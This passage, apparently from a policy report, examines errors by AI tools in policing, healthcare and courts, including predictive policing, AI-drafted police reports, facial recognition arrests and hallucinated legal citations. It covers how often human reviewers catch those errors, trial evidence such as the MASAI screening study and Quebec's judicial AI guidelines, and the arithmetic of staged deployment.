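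A false forecast sends a patrol somewhere it was not needed, and the people stopped there may never know why the officers came. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's predictions in many American cities fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods, though the company disputed the data used. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored individuals instead of places, and its deputies repeatedly visited the people on the resulting list at home. The office later admitted in a legal settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

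Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took over parts of the business. SoundThinking sells a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter, so one company now supplies both gunshot alerts and crime forecasts. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces had used some kind of predictive system, and that August the government announced plans for a crime map that uses AI to predict where crimes will happen. Plainfield's results are weak evidence of how accurate these newer systems are. A force can run the same check on its own supplier by storing each prediction before the shift begins and comparing it with what happened.

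### Machine-written police reports

Draft One, sold by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer fills in marked gaps, corrects the text and signs it. The product's main selling point is saving time. In 2024 a sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press that it had produced in eight seconds a report that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes.

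That compares a draft with a finished report. Adams and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, measured the whole task in a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no significant difference in the time officers took to write reports with and without AI assistance. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no saving in a trial, partly because officers had to review the drafts. Axon points to other departments that report large savings. Results may well differ with the kind of report and with how carefully officers read the draft, since skipping the review saves the most time.

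The known errors in AI-written police reports range from absurd to serious. In Heber City, Utah, drafting software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept AI-written reports. They cited an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, an error that readers could mistake for an ordinary detail. Software that works from audio also leaves out anything that officers saw but did not say aloud.

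No good independent error rate exists for these drafts, and Axon's design makes it harder to produce one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had finished with it. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid disclosure problems for customers. Without the original, nobody can tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer. Hospitals have the same problem with notes from ambient scribes.

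General-purpose AI assistants can also introduce false information into police work. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI and blamed an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the fictitious match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that Copilot links to its sources and encourages users to check them. Looking up the club's fixtures would have shown that the match never took place.

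A review by the chief inspector of constabulary found several other inaccuracies in the case for the ban, and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. The invented match may have gone uncorrected because it supported that decision. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who then retired. The actual match had been played two months earlier, without the visiting supporters.

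### Errors that stay hidden

A search usually exposes a false weapon alarm within minutes, when it turns up a laptop or a crisp packet. Someone may already be in handcuffs by then, but the institution gets a reliable count of its false positives. Officers also respond to a gunshot alert within minutes, but most of the time they leave without knowing whether it was right. When a crime forecast is wrong, officers have a quiet shift and may not recognize the error.

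Errors in text can stay hidden the longest. A false sentence in a police report may surface only if a defence lawyer compares it with the video, and many cases end in a guilty plea before anyone does. The West Midlands error came out because a disputed ban on football supporters drew attention from journalists and members of parliament that few intelligence reports receive.

Missed guns and gunshots mostly go unrecorded, as do the people whom live facial recognition misses. A police force that waits for complaints will therefore get a fair idea of its false weapon alarms but learn very little about other errors. To find those, it has to fire test shots at known times, carry test weapons through the scanners, and compare a random sample of machine-written reports with the recordings.

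## How often human reviewers catch the errors

Most institutions that use these tools rely on a person to check the output. Police in Boulder, Colorado, use Draft One for some of their reports, and the City of Boulder tells the public that an officer reviews and approves every one, "ensuring accuracy and ownership of the information". That describes a procedure without giving any evidence of how well it works. Reviewers miss some errors, just as the tool makes some, and an institution needs both rates to know how many errors will do their work on a patient or a suspect:

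errors that take effect = errors made × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers find and correct before they take effect. In the UC Davis pilot of an ambient scribe, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. About 40 of those errors would have ended up in patients' records if doctors caught 90% of them, and about 180 if they caught 55%.

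A tool's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch can affect each other. Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of documents and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, so 1% of the finished documents are wrong. If a better tool makes an error in only 5% of documents, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 70% of the errors, then 1.5% of the finished documents are wrong.

The judge in the Mississippi case said the order had skipped his chambers' usual review, so reviewers had little chance to catch its errors. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* attributes that order and a withdrawn ruling in New Jersey to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. But skipping a review is a different failure from trusting the machine during one, and it needs a different remedy.

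### A trial of discharge papers

One of the few measurements of a catch rate in real care comes from a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to one of two kinds of discharge papers. Doctors either assembled the papers from templates as usual or edited a draft by a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, gives the results for two types of error:

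| Type of error | In the drafts | Removed by doctors | Left in | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors survived, or about one for every three drafts. A hospital that tracked only edits would have thought the review was working well, because doctors edit for many reasons besides accuracy. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described replacing informal wording and shortening drafts that were too long.

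The gap between the two types of error is too wide to be due to chance. An unsupported addition clashes with what the doctor remembers or with the patient's chart, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation is usually a real medical term in a plausible place. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The exact rates are much less certain, because with only 22 abbreviation errors, the true catch rate for them could be from about 11% to 50%. The table does not cover omissions.

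None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy judged seriously consequential. This is reassuring, because catching 55% of errors may be tolerable if the rest are mostly harmless. But only 58 of the records involved an AI draft, and by the rule of thumb for zero events, up to about 5% of such records could contain a serious error. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

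Reviewers have done better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research on notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Because results differ between studies, a hospital can't assume that its reviewers will match another study's catch rate, just as it can't assume the same error rate.

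### Police who skipped the check

Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and look for other evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) found that some officers appeared to treat the match as a fact. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Reporters identified 75 American departments that used the software, and 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of those, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

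A department counts toward the 15 out of 23 whether its officers skipped the check once or every week, so the figure doesn't show how often officers skip it. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty. The departments with detailed records may also be more careful than the rest. But the finding does show that having a written rule doesn't guarantee that officers follow it.

Some officers compared the photos by eye or showed the suspect's picture to a witness, but both checks rely on the same resemblance that produced the match. Near St. Louis, detectives showed a line-up to an assault victim who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, then picked Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had suggested, after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

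Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. A line-up built around a face match is not independent of that match, so it adds far less than a second independent check would.

After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers must collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant to arrest someone picked out by face recognition software. The people who approve warrants could enforce such a rule, but they may trust the software too. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, asked 1,019 police and legal professionals to imagine they were a judge deciding whether police could search a robbery suspect's home. A source was 75% sure of the suspect's identity. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher when the source was face recognition software than when it was an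 anonymous informant, and just as high as for an eyewitness. Some participants said they would probably issue the warrant even though they did not trust the software. Only about 3% of the sample were judges, so the result is better evidence about police officers and lawyers than about judges.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In ordinary work, nobody knows whether a reviewer who accepted a wrong suggestion would have got the answer right without it. Researchers can find out in experiments, where they know the correct answers and decide when the machine will be wrong.

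*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The product was fictitious, and radiologists might behave differently with real patients and a tool they know.

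Training doesn't stop reviewers from missing errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the AI, so some of the doctors who scored well may not have seen the flawed recommendations.

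Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a milder effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI prediction. About 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a faulty prediction. This figure is lower than the one in the mammogram study partly because the measure is narrower. Overall, the experts' estimates improved with the AI, so a tool that sometimes misleads its users can still be worth having.

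There is less evidence from real clinics, but some of it is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which doctors saw patients with or without a chatbot's help. The two groups' clinical notes were indistinguishable in an analysis, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have caught them.

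Judges, by contrast, sometimes seem to disregard AI advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that AI advice has a "modest or nonexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who ignores a risk score avoids its errors but also misses the benefit when it is right. In another experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then revised their forecasts after receiving advice. They gave an algorithm's advice 6% more weight than an experienced judge's, but 79% gave less than half weight to whatever advice they received.

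*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that officials in the Spanish region of Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners whom it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may have good reason to accept most of the low-risk ratings, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that they trust the tool blindly. An institution with a similar figure should look at the high-risk ratings separately.

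These studies concern risk scores, and much less is known about how well judges catch errors in AI-written text. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest court experiment so far, with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani case law and statutes, along with training in how to use it. A second group received the tool with only general training, and a third received only the general training. Appeals fell slightly in districts where more judges had both the tool and the specific training. But the researchers do not report hallucination rates, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Without a count of the tool's errors, nobody can calculate what share of them the judges caught. Appeals are a poor substitute, because an error leads to an appeal only if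 somebody notices it and can afford to contest it.

### How to measure the catch rate

An institution can plant errors of its own, as these experiments did. It takes drafts or matches with known answers, inserts the kinds of mistake the tool makes, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal queue. Staff should know that this will happen, but not when. Someone outside the review keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that get through before they can affect a case. A police force could give an investigator a volunteer's photo as a face-search match and see whether the investigator rules the volunteer out.

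The planted errors should be rare. About a quarter of the suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, as were half of those that the misled doctors in Pakistan received, and people who keep finding mistakes probably read more carefully than people who have just approved fifty good drafts. But rare errors produce results slowly. A hospital that produces 2,000 drafts a month and plants an error in one of every 50 gets 40 results a month. That is enough to discover that doctors miss most wrong abbreviations, but the hospital would need about 200 planted errors for each group of reviewers it compared to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%.

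The other method, which Yesil recommends, is to compare raw drafts with the signed versions. This comparison shows only what reviewers changed. To find what they missed, someone also has to check each draft against the recording or chart, list its errors, and look for them in the signed version. Checking a hundred drafts this way would reveal real errors, including omissions, whereas a test with planted errors covers only the kinds someone thought to plant.

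Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires keeping the AI's drafts, which Draft One did not do when the digital rights group EFF examined it. The ACLU (2024) doubts that police officers will review AI-written reports carefully enough, and a force cannot test whether they do without the drafts. A buyer should require in the contract that the product keep them.

Either test should count errors by type and severity, since the 55% average in the discharge trial included rates of both 82% and 27%. It should also count correct material that reviewers removed or changed. An institution needs to repeat the test from time to time, because reviewers may come to trust the tool more or lose the skill to do the work without it.

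### How to raise it

The evidence is mixed for a popular remedy, asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues had 150 laypeople in Spain judge three mock criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system, which was wrong in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answer, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

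The first judgment was much better, but most of the benefit disappeared because people could abandon that judgment. An institution that uses this method should record the first answer and send any disagreement with the tool to a second person, who doesn't know which answer came from the tool. When the tool is right, people are less accurate if they judge before seeing its advice. In the two cases with correct advice, 63.2% of those who saw the advice before judging got both right, against 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it.

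Deciding before seeing the AI's output works for a diagnosis or a face comparison. When the AI drafts a document, the closest equivalent is for the doctor to note the diagnosis, drugs and plan before opening the draft, then compare the two. That should make omissions easier to notice, though it takes some of the time the draft was meant to save.

Reviewers also need enough time. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins describes an experiment that gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to make a prediction with AI advice, which the researchers had sometimes reversed. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed advice. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make the experts err more often, but it made their errors larger. A manager can time careful reviewers to set a minimum time per draft, then calculate how many drafts one person can check in a shift.

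Warnings may help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, plus a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation based on the scores of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true difference could be as small as 1.4. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the ratings. A green rating on a wrong recommendation could also make doctors more likely to accept it. Explanations from the tool itself are less promising. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

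When reviewers keep missing one type of error, stopping the tool from making it is often easier than getting reviewers to catch it. The hospital in the discharge trial could set its software to leave abbreviations as the doctor wrote them, or to expand only those on an approved list.

### Does a thorough check cancel the time saved?

A randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant time saving from AI when it measured the whole task of writing a report. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients. It also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

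Other results are better. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues) found that the median time doctors in South Korea took to write an emergency discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 when they edited an AI draft. The edited notes also scored higher for correctness than notes written by hand, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. However, they scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited drafts, so the doctors had cut some useful material. Doctors can read a short note in 32 seconds, but they would hardly have time to check it against a chart.

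Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, timed himself writing a 130-page ruling and later had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the same public filings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the results suggest AI-assisted rulings can be faster even with fact-checking. But Rodriguez had already written the ruling when he turned to the AI draft, and a judge new to the case would need longer to check it.

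A tool saves the time the work takes by hand minus the time a proper check takes. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. At that rate, the tool saves 5.5 minutes on a note that would take ten minutes to write, but nothing on one that would take four. If a tool saves time only when people skip the check, the institution should stop using it for that task rather than let them skip it.

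It helps to choose tasks that are much quicker to check than to do. A lawyer may need hours to find a relevant precedent, but only minutes to check that the case exists and supports the argument. In Pakistan, the specific training moved judges towards tasks such as improving their own text, and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers take longer to verify. A district with median exposure to judges who had the tool and that training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

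## Deciding whether to use a tool, and how fast

Reviewers miss some errors even when they have time to check, so an institution has to decide whether a tool's benefits outweigh the errors that remain, and how many people to expose to it at first. Some people would deploy the tool now and hold a professional responsible for each result. Others would introduce it in stages, and some would prohibit certain uses however well the tool performs.

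### Deploying now

Supporters of fast deployment point out that radiologists already miss cancers, lawyers misquote cases, and police officers walk past people they are looking for. If a tool prevents some of those mistakes, delaying it also harms people, although nobody can identify them. Supporters see little need for a further safeguard because the doctor or judge who signs the result is already accountable for the same work done by hand.

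Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the police now have to explain "why we would choose not to" use live facial recognition cameras, and that Parliament should avoid over-regulating them. He points to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and to the trained officers who review every alert.

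In the courts, the argument over whether to use AI is mostly about people who can't afford a lawyer. A Quebec judge fined Jean Laprade, a 74-year-old defendant, C$5,000 for citing nonexistent cases in his submissions, according to Irish Legal News' *Quebec judge fines septuagenarian for using AI in submissions*. Laprade apologised, but said he could not have defended himself without AI. An unreliable chatbot harmed him, but he would still have had no lawyer if chatbots had been banned.

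The best evidence for this position comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI sorted them into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

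Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

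| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase in detection from an earlier analysis. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that increase and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

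The result for interval cancers is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%, a difference of about 11 cancers. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result narrowly met that threshold.

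The higher detection rate is better established, but some of the extra detections may not have helped patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Later screening would probably have found some of the rest in time. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily, and the sensitivity figure counts their diagnoses as successes.

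MASAI is a good reason to use AI in screening but a weak reason to skip the stages, since the researchers ran a randomised trial with interim safety results before they suggested adopting it. Even then, in a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026), lead author Jessie Gommers said only that the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. But the last woman joined in December 2022, and the final results didn't come out until January 2026. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would have found about 140 more cancers with AI in each year that it waited.

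Ambient scribes offer patients much less, at least in extra appointments. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study at five American hospitals that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribe users spent 16 minutes (10%) less a day on documentation and saw one extra patient every two weeks. The time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly.

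Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. Regular use may save more time, or the people who gain most from a scribe may use it most. Other studies link scribes to less burnout, and the senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, doubts that the minutes saved fully explain the reduction, so the time figures may understate the benefit to doctors. Still, a hospital that tests a scribe for another six months gives up only about 13 visits per clinician.

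### Going in stages

People who favour a staged rollout accept that delay can do harm, but they argue that nobody knows beforehand whether a tool will help in a particular place. Epic's sepsis warning performed much worse at Michigan's hospitals than the company's fact sheet reported, and an AI scribe that works in a quiet clinic may fail in a noisy one. They would therefore start with a few users, measure the results, and widen use only if they are good enough.

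A supervised pilot can also replace unsupervised use. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes judges who were already using ChatGPT and similar products on their own. In one survey before the pilot, nine of 13 judges used AI at least occasionally. In its *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results*, the court says it preferred to supervise the practice "rather than letting this use evolve in an unstructured way".

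The pilot ran for 98 days, ending in March 2026, and gave 22 judges access to nine assistants for tasks such as revising and translating text and finding statutory provisions. Some judges started late, and others lost access before the end. The assistants were not allowed to draft judgments. There were 893 sessions, and the court documented fewer than ten hallucinations. Of the judges who answered the final survey, 63% recommended a broader deployment.

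The Superior Court of Québec learned more about what judges thought of the tools than about how often the tools made mistakes. Its count of hallucinations depends largely on judges noticing them, and the court concedes that users may miss rare errors. Test questions exposed a hallucination by the citation assistant, which had a 90.9% approval rating from its users. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took so much work. A pilot like this can show that judges find a tool useful without showing that it is safe to give to the rest of the court.

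Supporters of faster deployment also object that a slow pilot may test software that nobody will use by the time it ends. The Quebec court postponed its launch by several weeks because Microsoft changed the underlying model and staff had to retest every assistant. MASAI's final results describe screenings from 2021 and 2022. A pilot should therefore be short, or the institution should expect to repeat part of it on the current version.

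### Keeping police cameras off the street

Some objections do not depend on how often a tool is wrong. Live facial recognition scans every passer-by, and Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues that this puts everyone under constant surveillance, when the police should monitor only people they suspect.

In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett calls on the Met to stop using the cameras immediately and on Parliament to limit them by law to the most serious crimes, with no use by private companies. She also wants the full costs published, along with assessments of bias in the watchlists, locations and tactics. No specific law authorises the cameras. Her research found that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average.

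A well-run pilot could produce the cost figures and the bias assessments, but it could not resolve the objection to scanning people who are not under suspicion, because that is a disagreement about what the police should be allowed to do.

Timilehin Ojo of INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, adds an argument about proportion in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. British officials scanned more than 10,000 faces over several months on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead, and each deployment cost at least £50,000. In February 2026 they searched for 6,535 suspected immigration offenders and found none.

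Ojo also warns that authoritarian governments fill watchlists with dissidents. In April, Russian police detained a rock singer whom a system had mistaken for a Ukrainian journalist convicted in his absence. More accurate software would have spared the singer but made the journalist easier to catch. Campaigners weaken the argument about watchlists when they mix it with complaints about error rates, because police can answer those complaints with a better algorithm.

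That same month, Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, lost a legal challenge to the Met's policy. The system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The claimants accepted that the police may use the technology in principle, but argued that the policy, adopted in September 2024, left officers too much freedom over where to use it and whom to look for.

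Two judges disagreed and held that the Met's rules for deploying the cameras were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, according to *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice's summary of its ruling. The Met may deploy the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or when it has intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular location. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider whether it is proportionate.

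The judges decided much less than Rowley claimed when he said the judgment "confirms that we are deploying this technology responsibly and with care". They said they were not concerned with the merits of facial recognition, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a separate claim under equality law. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the court as calling the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted". The Met may lawfully use its cameras under this policy, but the judgment does not settle the political question of whether it should.

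The European Union (EU) has answered that question differently. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority before each use. The Met's routine deployments, with about 18,000 people on the watchlist, would be hard to fit into those exceptions.

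The EU also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its own. It bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasts of where burglaries will happen.

However, the EU's ban on live cameras does not cover searches of still images after a crime, which police may run under the rules for high-risk systems. Still-image searches preceded at least 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, whereas the Met reports no arrests on false alerts from its live cameras. The EU based its distinction on how many innocent people the police scan, and an institution that cares most about wrongful arrests might choose different limits.

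### Quebec's limits on judges

Judges in Quebec have restricted AI in their own work. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment for more than C$120 million in a commercial fraud case cited case law that did not exist. The defendants have appealed. Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee treats the judge's use of AI as a fact in the commentary *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (2026), but National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that nobody has confirmed it. The court says only that the judgment came before its pilot.

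The report gave the courts a sense of urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). On 31 August the heads of Quebec's four levels of court signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines recommend that judges not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence, assessing credibility, deciding the outcome or drafting any part of the reasoning in a decision.

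In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief justices object to judges using generative AI on both principled and practical grounds. They write that judging is a human act that AI cannot perform "even in part" (translated from French). AI has no conscience and cannot be held accountable. The courts also have no approved, secure tool, but a better product would remove only this practical objection.

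Judges may still consider using AI for limited tasks, such as correcting or translating their own text (but not draft judgments), finding information in a given document, or producing a purely descriptive summary. They have to check the result against the source. The guidelines' optional checklist also includes whether the judge worked out an analysis before consulting the tool. This precaution had mixed results in the Spanish experiment with mock criminal cases.

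Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the principle but thinks the permitted uses are unworkable. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he points out that judges may not give AI their case notes or confidential material and must first vet any documents from the parties, and he asks what is left. According to the checklist, very little information about a judge's deliberations is free of such restrictions.

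Shniger is right about summaries. The courts let AI restate what a witness said but not decide what is relevant. But every summary leaves out some of the testimony, and choosing what to leave out means deciding what is relevant. A judge who reads only the summary would not notice the omissions.

In April the Superior Court's report recommended offering the assistants to all its judges who volunteered. The guidelines the court adopted four months later don't mention the pilot, and describe the courts as having no authorised tool. If judges keep using commercial chatbots privately, the court will have less control than it had during the pilot. Judges also have no duty to disclose that they used AI, as Lee points out, so the losing side may find out only by looking up every citation.

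The case for keeping AI out of legal reasoning is still strong, because the parties are entitled to a decision by the person who heard them. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in which every authority cited in the analysis was either invented or irrelevant. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court concluded that the arbitrator had handed the decision itself to AI, but added that using AI would not invalidate every award. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, similarly says in its guidelines for courts that people must have access to a human judge and that the output of generative AI is never binding.

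### What delay costs

For uses that nobody wants to rule out, simple arithmetic helps to test the argument for introducing a tool in stages. Suppose a tool affects 100,000 people a year. If it harms one in 1,000 on balance, a full launch harms 100 people in the first year, while a pilot covering 5% of the 100,000 harms five. If it helps one in 1,000 instead, the pilot helps five people, and 95 others miss out on help that a full launch would have given them.

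So a one-year pilot either prevents 95 harms or gives up 95 benefits. If the two outcomes are equally likely and equally important, the pilot gains nothing on average. Going slowly is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, and people who defend it have to explain why the harms are more likely or more important than the benefits.

They can be unequal in several ways. Let p be the chance that the tool harms people on balance, and w how much worse a harm is than a missed benefit. Let T be the length of the pilot in years, and D how long a full launch would go on harming people before somebody noticed and stopped it. If the pilot gives the right answer, a 5% pilot is better than a full launch when:

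p × w × (D − 0.05 × T) > (1 − p) × 0.95 × T

The table shows how likely harm has to be before the pilot is the better choice.

| Pilot lasts | Harm from a full launch lasts | A harm counts as | Pilot is better if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 missed benefit | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 1 missed benefit | 19% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 5 missed benefits | 17% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1 missed benefit | 16% |
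| 1 year | 3 months | 1 missed benefit | 83% |

A short pilot is easier to justify than a long one because it gives up fewer benefits. Irreversible harm deserves more weight, and harm that would go unnoticed lasts longer, so both favour a pilot. The bottom row supports moving faster. If an institution would spot harm within three months of a full launch, a year-long pilot makes sense only when the tool is probably harmful.

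This arithmetic assumes the pilot would reveal the harm, but often it would not. A 5% pilot covers 5,000 people. If a harm is easy to trace to the tool, such as an arrest after a wrong face match, five cases would be hard to miss. But if the harm is a medical complication that 1% of patients get anyway, about 50 of the 5,000 would have it without the tool and 55 with it, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by seven either way.

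To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need roughly 165,000 patients in each of two groups, more than the tool reaches in a year. A pilot therefore has to count something more common than injuries, such as wrong drugs in draft notes and the share of them that doctors correct. If it counts only injuries and finds none, the institution will have delayed the full rollout and learned very little.

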